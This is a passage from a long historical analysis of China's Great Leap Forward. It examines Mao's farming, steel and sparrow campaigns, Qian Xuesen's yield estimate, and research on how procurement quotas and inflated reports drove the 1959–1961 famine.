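In 1956 and early 1957 the party invited intellectuals to criticize it, under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". In June 1957 it turned on those who had done so. During the Anti-Rightist Campaign it labelled more than half a million people "rightists", who could lose their careers or spend years in a labour camp. Historians still dispute whether Mao had set a trap or was shocked by how much criticism he got.

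Iris Chang's *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), a biography of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, shows how the campaign worked among scientists. (A Beijing publisher cut nearly all of the relevant chapter from its 2011 edition, and two scholars later translated it in full.) In May 1957 Qian Weichang, who had once worked with Qian Xuesen in California, and five other Beijing professors drafted a proposal for more academic freedom. The next month, scientists had to attend meetings to denounce him. Qian Xuesen sat through one in silence. On 17 July, in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, he called his former friend a liar and a vicious political schemer. He knew what such accusations could do, since the United States had accused him of being a communist and deported him in 1955.

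Scientists had been afraid before 1958. Wang (2018), in *Theory Attached to Practice*, describes the "thought remolding" sessions of 1951 and 1952, at which Western-trained researchers confessed to bourgeois habits while their colleagues and former students denounced them. A scientist in Shanghai and his wife killed themselves, and a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences attempted suicide. The pressure also reached the villages in 1957. According to *The Grain Problem in the Great Leap Forward*, officials held "great debates" on the state's compulsory grain purchases, and the press taught that anyone who opposed the purchases opposed socialism. A farmer who said that an order from above would ruin his crop could therefore sound like an opponent of socialism.

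### The eight-point charter and close planting

Mao summed up his farming policy in eight Chinese characters, which became known as the eight-point charter for agriculture. They stood for soil improvement (including deep ploughing), fertilizer, water control, good seed, close planting, plant protection, field management and better tools.

Most of this is ordinary good advice. Any agronomist would tell farmers to look after their seed, water and fertilizer, and would then work out how much of each a particular field needed. Close planting is different because it means reducing the spacing, whatever it is now. Where farmers sow too thinly, sunlight falls on bare earth and extra plants will raise the harvest, but it was a mistake to expect the gain to continue as planting became denser.

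Beyond a certain density, plants shade each other and each gets less water and nitrogen, so it produces fewer and smaller grains. The stems grow tall and weak and fall over, and fungal disease spreads in the damp, still air between them. A very crowded field can yield less than a normal one, and planting it uses much more seed that people could have eaten. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. In October 1958 the cover of *Peking Review*, the state's English-language weekly, advertised an article on China's "revolution in farming methods" alongside one announcing "the last nail in the coffin" of diminishing returns.

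Reports that reached Beijing appeared to show that close planting produced extraordinary yields. On 8 June 1958, according to an essay by the business writer Wu Xiaobo (2009), Suiping county in Henan province reported a wheat yield of 2,105 jin per mu (about 16 tonnes per hectare). Four days later a collective farm in the county claimed 3,520 jin per mu (about 26 tonnes per hectare). Newspapers called such records "satellites", after the Soviet Sputnik. Officials commonly produced them by digging up ripe plants from several fields at night and packing them into one. Visitors then saw an enormous crop on a very densely planted plot, so the fraud seemed to confirm that close planting worked.

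By April 1959 Mao was retreating. In a letter to officials that month, he asked them to ignore impossible targets and to let old, middle-aged and young farmers settle the planting density among themselves. (A reader's comment on Pekingnology paraphrases the letter but misdates it to 1969.)

### Deep ploughing and the plough that farmers hung on the wall

Supporters of deep ploughing argued that loose soil lets roots grow deeper, where they find more water and can support a denser crop. This is true of some compacted soils, up to a point. But most of a field's organic matter and nitrogen is in a thin upper layer. Turning the soil over several feet deep, as work teams did in some places, buries that layer and brings up poor subsoil. In a rice field, it also breaks the hard layer under the mud that keeps the water in, so the field drains. People did much of the digging with hand tools, while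 they had other work to do.

A dispute about a plough shows how objections were treated. The animal-drawn plough, which had two wheels and two shares, came from the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. It cut deeper and faster than Chinese ploughs and suited sandy or light clay soils. Wang Mingde, in *Why Did A Plough Matter?*, explains that it was expensive, hard to use and unsuited to terraces, small plots or the rice fields of the south. In 1956 Mao's plan for agriculture called for six million of them within three to five years. Factories made 1.7 million that year, but farmers bought only half and returned about a sixth of the ones they bought. Many of the rest ended up on farmhouse walls and became known as "hanging ploughs".

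The objectors won at first. In June 1956 the *People's Daily* cited the plough's spread in the south as an example of rash planning. But after the Anti-Rightist Campaign Mao forced the more cautious leaders to retreat, and early in 1958 the Ministry of Agriculture set out to "restore the reputation" of the plough. That April the *People's Daily* now blamed its failure on peasant conservatism stirred up by rightists, though the plough worked no better in paddies than it had in 1956. Wang Mingde thinks Mao's side knew about its faults, but they seem to have believed that with enough modification it would work almost anywhere.

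Confidence in intensive methods then led Mao to the more dangerous idea that China could farm less land because small areas would yield so much. Under his "three-thirds" plan, a third of the land would grow crops and the rest would lie fallow or grow trees or flowers. Time's *Red China Forward in Reverse* (1960) reported that peasants sowed nearly 10 per cent less land in 1959 and were supposed to make up the difference by deep ploughing and heavy fertilizing, though China was very short of fertilizer. The exact figure is uncertain because foreign reporters had poor access to Chinese farms.

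### Steel from back yards

Mao wanted China to overtake Britain in industrial output within fifteen years. In August 1958 he told the Politburo that steel production must reach 10.7 million tonnes that year, double the 1957 output. The existing mills could not produce that much, so he called on the whole population to build furnaces. He soon hoped for 120 million tonnes by 1962 and 700 million in the 1970s.

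The idea had some basis, because Chinese smiths had smelted iron in small furnaces for centuries. But those smiths were skilled and chose their ore and fuel with care. A smelter burns a carbon fuel, usually charcoal or coke, to strip the oxygen from the ore, and adds limestone to carry off impurities. The iron absorbs carbon in the process, which makes it brittle. Turning it into steel requires burning most of that carbon out again at around 1,500°C and stopping at the right moment. Backyard furnaces of brick or clay lost too much heat for this, and nobody there could measure what was in the metal. Raw coal also damages the iron, because sulphur from the coal makes it crack when a smith tries to work it.

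Many furnaces had no ore, so people fed them cooking pots, door handles and window frames. The iron came out as useless lumps that still counted towards the target. At the institute where Qian Xuesen was building China's missiles, serious work stopped. One rocket specialist told Chang that the scientists gathered scrap from streets and rubbish heaps and stirred it over a fire like frying vegetables. According to Chang, nearly 100 million farmers left the fields to make steel. Crops rotted in the fields, or at railway stations while the trains carried scrap, and people cut down the trees on whole hillsides for fuel.

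Mao had certainly heard the objection about pace. In 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai and Liu Shaoqi, another senior leader, had resisted targets far beyond what the economy could deliver, which they called "rash advance". By the time the furnaces went up, Zhou had apologized for his caution. To explain the problem with sulphur, an engineer would have had to contradict a policy that the premier no longer dared to question.

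### The sparrow campaign

A hygiene campaign in 1952 targeted flies, mosquitoes, rats, fleas and lice, which can all spread disease, but not sparrows. In November 1955, while drafting a long-term farm plan with provincial leaders, Mao heard from farmers that sparrows ate their grain. He put the birds on a new list of "four pests", with rats, flies and mosquitoes, to be eliminated within seven years. *The Globalization of the "Sparrow Question"* (Geng Jin, 2023) quotes the draft, which put off a decision on crows until someone had studied whether killing them was wise, though Mao took no such precaution with sparrows.

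The case for killing sparrows came from multiplying the grain one bird ate by the number of birds. In January 1956 the *People's Daily* cited an Academy of Sciences test in which one sparrow ate about three litres of grain a year, and concluded that the country lost as much to sparrows as to rats. This left out the insects that sparrows eat. Sparrows live mostly on grain in winter, but they hunt insects in spring and summer, when the insects that attack rice and wheat multiply. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts insects at up to 70 or 80 per cent of what fledglings eat. A caterpillar that a sparrow takes in May leaves no descendants to eat the crop in August. Sparrows' net effect on a district's harvest depends on its crops and its insects, and nobody in China had yet measured that effect properly.

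*Eliminating the Four Pests*, a 2015 essay by a man who lived through the campaign, reports that an official from the Ministry of Agriculture asked the country's leading ornithologist, Zheng Zuoxin, for advice while the plan was still a draft. Zheng answered that there was little Chinese research on sparrows, that they did harm at harvest but a good deal of good while raising their young, and that the state should prevent the damage instead of exterminating the bird. According to the essay, the ministry did not take his advice. But on 8 January 1956 Zheng published an article in the *People's Daily* on how to kill sparrows, writing that over a whole year they did far more harm than good. China's state broadcaster now honours him as *The man who saved sparrows from catastrophe*, a description that leaves out the article. Geng thinks the national clamour carried Zheng along when he wrote it.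 Zheng continued his research, however, and in 1957 published a first analysis of what sparrows eat.

In the autumn of 1956, the Zoological Society discussed sparrows at its congress in Qingdao. Many members would not speak because Mao had already decided the matter, but several said that the sparrow was not a pest. The fullest objection came from Zhu Xi, a well-known biologist at the Academy of Sciences. He recalled that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, but had to import them after plagues of insects followed. He also cited cities in the United States and Australia that had brought in sparrows to control pests. He warned Mao that China needed more research before judging whether the bird did more harm than good.

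Zhu's precedents were weaker than they sound. Americans had imported the house sparrow, but the common sparrow in Chinese villages is the tree sparrow. Geng relates that Boston put up a monument to its sparrows for eating caterpillars, but American opinion had turned by the 1880s. In 1889, after dissecting the stomachs of birds from across North America, the Department of Agriculture recommended exterminating the sparrow, in a report that an adviser could have quoted to support Mao. Zhu's conclusion still holds, because he was asking for the kind of study that the Americans had made before deciding. The four Soviet specialists of 1929 had asked for much the same with vernalization.

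The biologists won a concession in 1957, when a revised version of the plan exempted sparrows in cities and forests. In February 1958 the party and government launched a national drive against the four pests, and between March and May Mao called for killing sparrows at one meeting after another. Cities joined in despite the exemption.

People frightened the sparrows into the air and kept them there until they dropped from exhaustion. In Shanghai, teams with gongs and red flags stood on roofs and roads from five in the morning on 27 April. They reported destroying 251,624 sparrows and eggs and 110,621 nests. In Beijing, more than 2,000 scientists and staff of the Academy took part, and Zheng directed operations while chasing birds himself. Others shot sparrows, poisoned them or pulled chicks from their nests. When some sparrows took refuge in the Polish embassy and the diplomats refused to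 let the hunters in, a crowd drummed outside for two days, and the Poles had to clear away the dead birds with shovels. In Kaifeng and Zhengzhou, people broke so many roof tiles that their houses leaked, and some people fell to their deaths. The 2015 essay says its author never saw a sparrow that had died of exhaustion, or met anyone who had seen one.

Frank and colleagues put the number of sparrows killed in 1958 and 1959 at about two billion. Nobody counted them, and local tallies came from officials with quotas to fill, so only the scale is reliable. In 1959 insects swarmed in the countryside and stripped the trees in many cities. Frank and colleagues compare counties that suited sparrows with counties that did not, and find that the killing reduced harvests.

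As the insects spread, scientists raised the matter again. On 27 November 1959 Zhang Jinfu, the party secretary of the Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report on the benefits and harm of sparrows, with data on their diet and a survey of foreign research. Zhang wrote that scientists did not entirely agree and that the balance varied with place and season. Many biologists, he added, were content with the plan as revised in 1957, but some cities had not followed it. By criticizing how officials had carried out the policy, he allowed Mao to change course without admitting that the policy had been wrong. Two days later Mao had the report circulated to a party meeting in Hangzhou. The Academy held two conferences and set up a research group under the biologist Tong Dizhou. On 18 March 1960 Mao wrote that people should stop killing sparrows and put bedbugs on the list instead, and in April the national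 legislature adopted the change.

Geng argues that grain output, not biology, decided the sparrow's fate. The state killed sparrows to raise output and stopped when it saw that killing them lowered output, but it still ordered the death of any sparrow that got into a granary. The timing fits this argument, since the scientists had made their main points in 1956 to little effect. But officials could have blamed the weather or saboteurs for the bare trees, and without the biologists, Mao might not have connected the insects with the birds.

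Most of the sparrows had been killed before the reversal. According to a popular story, China imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union, but Frank and colleagues could not find formal confirmation of the purchase. Zhu Xi did not suffer for his objection at the time. According to an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Zhu Xi (biologist)*, he directed the Institute of Experimental Biology from 1958 until he died in 1962, but people desecrated his grave during the Cultural Revolution.

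### A rocket scientist's estimate of the harvest

On 16 June 1958, days after the first "satellites", Qian Xuesen published a short article on how much grain a mu of land could produce. He reasoned from sunlight. If plants could use 30 per cent of the solar energy that fell on a field, and a fifth of what they made was edible, the yield would be more than twenty times the 2,000-odd jin that farms were then reporting. He gave a fuller calculation in a popular science magazine, which Wu quotes step by step:

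| Qian's assumption | Factor | Result (jin per mu) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants turn all the sunlight of a year into carbohydrate | | 940,000 |
| Leaves can use at most a sixth of the light | × 1/6 | about 156,000 |
| Half of the plant's dry weight is grain | × 1/2 | 78,000 |
| Cloudy days cost a quarter | × 3/4 | 58,500 |
| Crops grow only in the warm part of the year | × 2/3 | 39,000 |

The final figure equals about 290 tonnes per hectare. A very good wheat field today gives about 10.

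Qian's arithmetic is right, but two of his inputs are far too high. Carbohydrate stores about 17 megajoules per kilogram, so his first line implies that each square metre receives about 12 gigajoules of sunlight a year. The ground in eastern China gets roughly 5. Even after his deduction for cloud, he assumed nearly twice as much light as crops there receive. The larger error is his assumption that plants convert a sixth of that light. Leaves cannot use about half the energy in sunlight because it has the wrong wavelengths, and they lose most of the rest in the chemistry of photosynthesis. The theoretical maximum for wheat or rice is below 5 per cent, and a good field converts about 1 per cent over a season. If 1 per cent replaces the sixth and his other steps stay the same, the answer falls from 39,000 jin to 2,340. With a realistic amount of sunlight as well, it falls to about 1,300 jin,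 close to the yield of that very good field.

Even a correct ceiling would have been of little use to farmers, because sunlight limits a crop only when it has enough of everything else, and in China in 1958 it did not. Grain is around 1.5 per cent nitrogen by weight, so a harvest of 290 tonnes per hectare would remove over 4 tonnes of nitrogen, some fifteen to twenty times what farmers now put on a hectare of heavily fertilized land. Qian had hedged by writing that yields could keep rising provided there was enough water and fertilizer, but farmers could not meet that condition.

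Accounts differ on how far Qian's article persuaded Mao. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, wrote that Mao believed it and for a while worried about what to do with too much food. The party historian Luo Pinghan argues that Mao, who came from a farming family, half doubted the record yields until a scientist explained them. The physicist Fang Lizhi blamed Qian's calculation for giving the Leap a scientific basis. On 11 July 1959, during the party's meeting in Lushan, Mao told Li Rui and others that people's ideas had "of course" run wild, given the mood of the 1958 party congress, Qian's article and constant good news.

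Mao was explaining away a failure when he said this, and a famous scientist was a convenient excuse. Li Rui was in the room, so his recollection is not fully independent of Mao's remark. The dates suggest that Qian's article had a modest effect. Mao had ordered millions of ploughs and condemned the sparrow more than two years before it was published, and Suiping's first records also came out before it. The article probably made Mao more willing to believe the larger claims that followed, and made those claims harder for others to dispute. Qian may have wanted to please Mao, feared for his own safety, or believed what he wrote. A Chinese journalist told Chang that decades later Qian still thought the article was scientifically sound.

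### Did these methods come from Lysenko?

Writers often describe the Leap's farming as a Chinese form of Lysenkoism, and China had indeed imported the doctrine. In 1952 the government removed Le Tianyu, the doctrine's most aggressive Chinese advocate, from his post at the Academy of Sciences because he had treated Western-trained scientists too harshly. But Wang shows that the government then promoted Michurin's biology harder than before, to make biologists serve farm production.

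In August 1956, another meeting in Qingdao allowed geneticists to resume teaching and research, but this did not make them safe. Hu Huakai (2020), in *Breaking without Building*, counts three waves of attacks on "bourgeois" thinking in Chinese science between the 1950s and the 1970s, the second at the end of the 1950s. The party leadership tried to stop such attacks in 1956 and 1961, with limited success. Lysenko's followers therefore still had influence in 1958, but the state no longer required anyone to agree with them.

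The case for a Soviet origin is strongest for close planting. Lysenko taught that plants of the same species do not compete with one another, which implied that crowding them would do no harm. Deep ploughing has a partial Soviet connection, since the favoured plough was a Soviet design. The furnaces had nothing to do with biology. Soviet officials had organized a sparrow hunt in the 1930s, but Geng looked for a direct link between foreign campaigns and the Chinese one and found none. Shergalin's history of the sparrow campaign (2015), in a Russian ornithology journal, says that it had its own Vavilovs and Lysenkos, which fairly describes the roles people played but not their theories. Zhu Xi, the campaign's most famous opponent, was right about sparrows, but he doubted Darwin and was wrong about heredity in much the way Lysenko was. Lin Mengyue's study of his ideas finds that he drew much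 of his case from a French follower of Lamarck.

The Leap's own propaganda also suggests that its ideas were mainly Chinese rather than Soviet. In 1958 the journal *Insect World* boasted that Chinese entomology had "cast off the foreign formulas". Sigrid Schmalzer, a historian of Chinese science, and the art historian Christine Ho quote this in *A Revolution Across Art and Science* (2026). They trace the principles behind the Leap's mass science mainly to Mao's own writings, in which knowledge comes from labour and practice. Local ambition also played a part, since officials new to their jobs had much to gain from showing enthusiasm. Wang Mingde finds, on a first look at the evidence, that the provinces most eager to promote the Soviet plough tended to have party secretaries who had taken up their posts only around 1955.

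Lysenko's ideas thus helped make one of the four orders look respectable, but Mao would probably have given the other three even if he had never heard of Lysenko.

### What lasted

Ho and Schmalzer also object to treating everything workers and peasants did in these years as folly. They accept an estimate of thirty million deaths and do not defend the policies that caused them. But the Leap also got large numbers of people to forecast the weather, redesign tools and produce biogas (a fuel made from rotting waste), often by combining local experience with formal science. In Guangxi, according to *Insect World*, peasants mixed local plants into a potent insecticide. The volume argues that such projects changed who could take part in making knowledge in China, and one chapter follows the legacy of the biogas programme.

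The claim is plausible for some of these projects, though the documents come from a time when nearly everyone reported success. The historian Jacob Eyferth, who praises the book, accepts that most of the innovations did not outlive the Leap and thinks the lasting change was in the culture of producing knowledge. When officials asked villagers what they knew, as in some of the weather work, they could learn something useful. But they seldom asked about the orders that mattered most to the harvest, even though farmers had already tested Mao's plough and hung it on the wall.

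## How much of the famine came from the technical errors?

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–1961, nearly all of them in the countryside. Nobody counted them at the time, so demographers estimate *excess deaths*, the number of deaths that occurred minus the number expected in normal years. Local registers missed many deaths, and scholars disagree about how many to add when they correct for this using later censuses and surveys. They also assume different normal death rates. In a population of about 650 million, changing that rate by one death per thousand a year changes the three-year total by about 2 million.

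Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, take the low figure from the demographer Ansley Coale (1981) and the high one from Frank Dikötter (2010), a historian who worked in party archives. Judith Banister's estimate of 30 million (1987) lies between them. The estimates differ partly because they cover different years. Lin and Yang, in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, cite another estimate of 30 million deaths for 1958 to 1962, along with 33 million lost or postponed births. Adding these births to the deaths gives the total population loss, which is sometimes mistaken for a death toll.

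A bad harvest and a famine are different events. The economist Amartya Sen showed that people have starved in countries with enough food because they could not get it. Lin and Yang complain that writers on the Leap often confuse what shrank the harvest with what killed people. Mao's orders on planting, ploughing, sparrows and steel could cause hunger by reducing the harvest or by misleading the state about its size.

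The figures below come from An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, except for the percentages, which are calculated from those figures. Counting the grain that the state sold back to villages would raise the figures in the last column somewhat.

| Year | Grain harvest (million tonnes) | Procurement (million tonnes) | Share taken | Left per rural person (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 170 | 51 | 30% | 228 |
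| 1957 | 195 | 46 | 24% | 273 |
| 1958 | 200 | 52 | 26% | 268 |
| 1959 | 170 | 64 | 38% | 193 |
| 1960 | 143 | 47 | 33% | 182 |
| 1961 | 148 | 37 | 25% | 209 |

### What the loss of the sparrows cost

The sparrow campaign is the only one of the four orders whose effect on the harvest anyone has measured directly. Frank and colleagues had no sparrow counts from the 1950s, so they scored each county by how well it suits sparrows, using modern bird sightings and data on soil, elevation, temperature and rainfall. They then compared how harvests changed after 1958 in counties with higher and lower scores. The comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all counties alike, such as a national policy, and of anything permanent about a county, such as poor soil.

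Their harvest figures come from 610 rural counties, where local historians compiled them in the 1990s, when they no longer had to please Mao. Harvests in the counties better suited to sparrows lagged behind those elsewhere from 1958 to 1961, but not before. For each standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) in the sparrow suitability score, rice output fell by a further 5.3 per cent and wheat by 8.7 per cent. Frank and colleagues calculate that China lost 27 million tonnes of rice and wheat over three years because of the sparrow killing, or 19.6 per cent of the total crop loss.

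Sweet potato harvests are partial evidence that insects did the damage. The crop grows underground, where locusts do not reach it, and its output rose more in areas suited to sparrows. However, the state let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves after 1960, and farmers short of rice for any reason would have planted them.

Frank and colleagues estimate the deaths at 1.95 million. That is about 4 per cent of the famine's dead if 45 million people died, and about 12 per cent if 16.5 million did. Their own figure of 6.5 per cent implies a total death toll of about 30 million.

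These numbers depend on how well a county's habitat score reflects the number of sparrows it lost. A suitable county may have had few birds, or its people may not have killed them all. Provinces with higher scores tended to report more sparrows killed, but the correlation was loose and the tallies were unreliable. Frank and colleagues also call the house sparrow the dominant species. If they scored counties for it instead of the tree sparrow, they measured habitat for the wrong species. No one has records of where the insects swarmed. Counties that suited sparrows might also have suffered more in those years for some other reason, though the results hold when Frank and colleagues control for crop suitability, local steel production and several other features of the Leap.

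The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for crops. When Frank and colleagues use the full range of scores and pool the years 1958 to 1961, they cannot distinguish the effect from zero. They find a clear effect only when they look at 1960 alone or split the counties into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. In that split, the high-scoring half had about five more deaths per thousand people each year.

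The state also took more grain from the sparrow counties. It raised their procurement quotas while their harvests fell, probably because planners expected better crops once the birds were gone. In 1960 the vice premier Tan Zhenlin still said that sparrows were mostly eradicated and yields were growing steadily. The wheat harvest in these counties fell furthest in 1961, but the extra deaths came mainly in 1960, when the state took an unusually large share of their grain. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the sparrows would have killed so many people without the procurement rules.

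### What else reduced the harvest

Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the collapse in the total grain harvest to two state policies: moving resources out of farming and taking too much grain from farmers. (Dennis Yang wrote this paper with Wei Li and the earlier one with Justin Lin.)

In the 2001 version, An and colleagues used provincial records from 1954 to 1977 to estimate how much more grain a province produced when it had more land, labour, fertilizer, machines or draft animals. They multiplied each estimate by the change in that input between 1957 and 1960. Land sown with grain, for instance, shrank by 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959, and farming lost 38 million workers in 1958 alone. Nobody had recorded how many of the remaining villagers worked at furnaces or on other projects, so An and colleagues used each province's steel output as a rough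 guide.

They also treated food as an input to farming, because starving farmers cannot plough or harvest properly. They estimated that leaving villages with 10 per cent less grain cut the next harvest by about 4 per cent. Procurement could therefore leave people hungry that winter and also shrink the crop they grew the following year.

That 2001 version attributed over 80 per cent of the fall to the two policies, compared with 61 per cent in the published version, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

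The 2001 calculation measured the weather by ratings collected in 1999, when the researchers asked local statisticians and agricultural experts to rate each year since 1954 on a five-point scale from very good to very bad. The researchers distrusted the official statistics on natural disasters because the government had blamed the famine on the weather and might have recorded policy failures as floods and droughts. By these ratings, bad weather explained 16 per cent of the fall. But experts who remembered 1960 as a year of starvation may also have remembered its weather as worse than it was. They rated the weather in 1973 almost as badly as in 1960, yet China brought in a record harvest in 1973. Lin and Yang make a similar point from the official statistics, in which natural disasters hit 15 per cent of cropland a year in 1959–1961 and 13 per cent in 1962–1963, when harvests were recovering.

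The 2001 calculation has no variable for close planting, deep ploughing or insects, though these may still have done harm. If an enthusiastic province lost a tenth of its wheat to close planting, it probably also made more steel and pushed more people into communal canteens, which An and colleagues used as a measure of radicalism, so the calculation would attribute some of the loss to those variables. If nearly every province made the mistake in 1959, the calculation could attribute the loss to weather or hunger, which also worsened that year. Nobody can therefore work out the effect of close planting from these shares.

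Technical error caused some of the diversion. The state took land and workers out of farming partly because it trusted its new farming methods, and it sent many of the workers to the useless furnaces. But moving labour into industry was also a choice about values, and Mao might have made it even if the furnaces had worked.

Justin Lin has another explanation for the poor harvests. Until 1958, he argues, a hard-working family could threaten to leave its collective if others did too little. Once the communes made membership compulsory, that threat disappeared and people worked less. Productivity did drop in 1959, and it stayed low until farming returned to households after 1978. An and colleagues found no clear effect from losing the right to leave, but they looked only at years of collective farming and so could not compare them with the later household farming.

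### Enough grain in the wrong places

Meng and colleagues calculate that, after procurement, rural China had enough grain from the 1959 harvest to give each person 2,329 calories a day. They estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth, and only 804 to stay alive. These averages are lower than an adult's needs because they include small children and the old.

Their estimate of the supply may be generous. An and colleagues give 193 kg per person for 1959, or about 1,900 calories a day. That is still more than twice the amount needed for survival, though some of the grain went for seed and animal feed. Rural people could not have died in such numbers if they had shared this grain evenly, so some places must have had far less than others.

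During the famine, more people died in provinces that grew more grain per head, although in normal years those provinces had somewhat lower death rates. Local officials had falsified many harvest figures, so Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population, and found the same pattern. It also appeared in the 1990 census, which showed unusually few survivors born around the famine in counties with good conditions for grain.

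They attribute it to how the state set procurement quotas. Planners estimated each region's harvest in advance from past harvests, subtracted what farmers would need to live and work, and set the quota at the remainder. Productive regions therefore owed a larger share. If the harvest fell below the estimate, poor communications and political tensions made it hard for officials to lower the quota.

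In an example with invented numbers, a rich county and a poor county have 100,000 people each. The state estimates each county's harvest, allows each person 200 kg of grain a year, and claims the rest of the estimated amount. Both harvests then come in 30 per cent below the estimate.

| | Rich county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest (tonnes) | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Fixed quota (tonnes) | 20,000 | 5,000 |
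| Actual harvest (tonnes) | 28,000 | 17,500 |
| Left after the quota (tonnes) | 8,000 | 12,500 |
| Left per person (kg) | 80 | 125 |

The rich county grew far more grain, but its people have less to eat. If many people die once they have less than 100 kg a year, there is a famine in the rich county and none in the poor one, although the two together kept an average of 102.5 kg per person, just enough for everybody. If the state had instead taken half of the rich county's actual harvest and a fifth of the poor county's, both would have kept 140 kg per person. The state would have received 17,500 tonnes rather than 25,000, and the cities and the export trade would have borne part of the loss.

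Even an honest forecast based on past harvests can cause hunger if the quota cannot change when the harvest falls short. Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths.

They attribute the rigidity largely to a weak state. Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* suggests that it could also be deliberate. It describes how Stalin's officials in the Soviet Union had to deliver their grain quotas whatever the conditions, a duty that became their "first commandment".

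### False reports and ambitious officials

Lies made the overestimates much worse. If the rich county's officials had claimed 50,000 tonnes, the same rule would have set a quota of 30,000, more than the county's entire harvest.

Something close to this happened in Guangshan county, Henan, according to figures from the journalist Jasper Becker that An and colleagues quote. Officials there reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the real one was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, which was less than a third of the reported harvest but 85 per cent of the real one. They collected 62,500 tonnes and then launched a brutal campaign to find the grain they thought peasants were hiding.

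The national figures were inflated as well. In 1958 the government forecast a harvest of 525 million tonnes and then announced 375 million. It cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million only in 1979, and An and colleagues suspect that even the last figure is about 6 per cent too high. In autumn 1959 the state took 64 million tonnes. That was 38 per cent of the real harvest of 170 million, but would have been 26 per cent of a harvest of 250 million, close to the ordinary share of 1957.

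Targets on this scale encouraged local officials to exaggerate. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) find that they competed to report inflated yields in line with Mao's hopes, and that the central government therefore organized no systematic relief until two years after the famine began.

Ambition also affected how much grain officials took. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compares provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, the rank below. Alternates had much to gain from promotion, while full members had little hope of reaching the Politburo. Provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher, and about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen conclude that political rank alone explains about 17 per cent of the excess death rate. The party did not assign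 leaders to provinces at random, so some of this difference may reflect the provinces themselves.

False reports can't excuse everything Beijing did. Net grain exports rose from an average of 2.1 million tonnes a year in 1953–1957 to almost 4 million in 1959. At the 1,871 calories per person per day that Meng and colleagues allow for a working population, the 1959 exports would have fed about 21 million people for a year. The state also held large reserves. It began to respond to the famine in the summer of 1960, after most of the victims had probably died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the villages, running down 30 million tonnes of reserves and importing more grain.

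### Why the shares overlap

These percentages can't be added together, because they measure different things. Li and Yang's 61 per cent is a share of the lost harvest, while Meng and colleagues' 32 to 43 per cent is a share of the deaths. Estimates of the harvest loss also overlap. The causes listed in the 2001 calculation account for 91 per cent of the fall in the harvest without counting sparrows, so adding the sparrows' 19.6 per cent would bring the total to more than 110 per cent.

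The causes also worked together. In the two-county example, the rich county would have had no deaths if the harvest had matched the estimate or if the quota had fallen with the harvest, so in that sense each cause is responsible for all the deaths. Many of the people who died because insects ate their crops also died because the state took the grain that was left, and their officials may have been hoping for promotion, so each study could count the same person.

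If Mao had avoided the sparrow campaign but made his other errors, China would have had roughly 9 million more tonnes of grain a year, or 16 kg for each rural person. In 1959 that would have raised the average amount of grain left in the villages from 193 kg to about 209 kg per person. This would have saved many lives, but the average would still have been lower than in 1954. Better planting and ploughing would have added more grain, though nobody knows how much.

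If Mao had instead ignored every specialist but taken the same share of the harvest in 1959 as in 1957, villagers would have kept about 237 kg of grain each. That is more than they kept in 1954, when the harvest was equally small but China had no famine of this kind. They would also have been stronger when they planted the next crop. The same share of the 1960 harvest would have left them only about 206 kg each, but that harvest was so poor partly because so many farmers were already starving.

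In *China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961*, Yang (2008) reviews the research and reaches a compatible view. He blames the fall in output mainly on diverted resources and malnourished farmers, and the famine on both scarcer grain and a system that favoured the cities.

The evidence therefore suggests that procurement and false reporting were the larger failure. Technical errors helped turn a growing harvest into a shrinking one, but even then the state could have prevented most of the deaths by taking less grain and releasing its reserves earlier. The two failures were connected, though, because officials could claim impossible harvests, and Beijing could base its grain demands on those claims, partly because Mao had endorsed methods that were supposed to produce such harvests. If agronomists had been free to say how much wheat a crowded field really yields, their estimates would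 have been relevant to procurement as well as planting.

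## Why did warnings fail to reach or move the ruler?

In the autumn of 1958 Mao seems to have believed that China had more grain than it could eat. By the following summer he knew that millions of people were going hungry, and he destroyed the career of a defence minister who wrote to him about the mistakes of the Great Leap Forward. Economists and other researchers have built several models of why dictators get bad advice, and these models explain Mao's mistake in 1958 much better than his decision in 1959.

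### A harvest of 375 million tonnes

Late in 1958 the Chinese government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, about double its figure for 1957 (185 million, later raised to 195 million). Jones and Poleman, in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China*, written during the crisis, estimated the true 1958 harvest at about 210 million tonnes. The later official figure is 200 million.

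Modest exaggeration at each level of government could have produced this number. If officials in the commune, the county, the prefecture and the province had each added 17 per cent to the figure they received from below, 200 million tonnes would have become 375 million. Some added far more. Officials in one county near Beijing reported that villagers had dug some 27,000 hectares by spade, and expected about 35 tonnes of wheat per hectare, ten times the average yield in Denmark, which had the highest in the world. An essay from the Association for Asian Studies describes how communes competed. If one forecast that its output would double, its neighbour would forecast a tripling. Anyone who questioned a target risked being labelled a rightist. Local party committees had also taken control of the statistical offices that might have corrected the figures.

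Jones and Poleman think the leaders briefly believed the claims. Their best evidence is that the top agricultural planners ordered farmers to sow less grain that autumn. Leaders who knew the truth might have boasted about the harvest to impress foreigners, but they had nothing to gain from a smaller crop the next year. Mao went to look for himself, but local officials had transplanted crops to the fields along his route, so he saw extraordinarily dense stands of grain.

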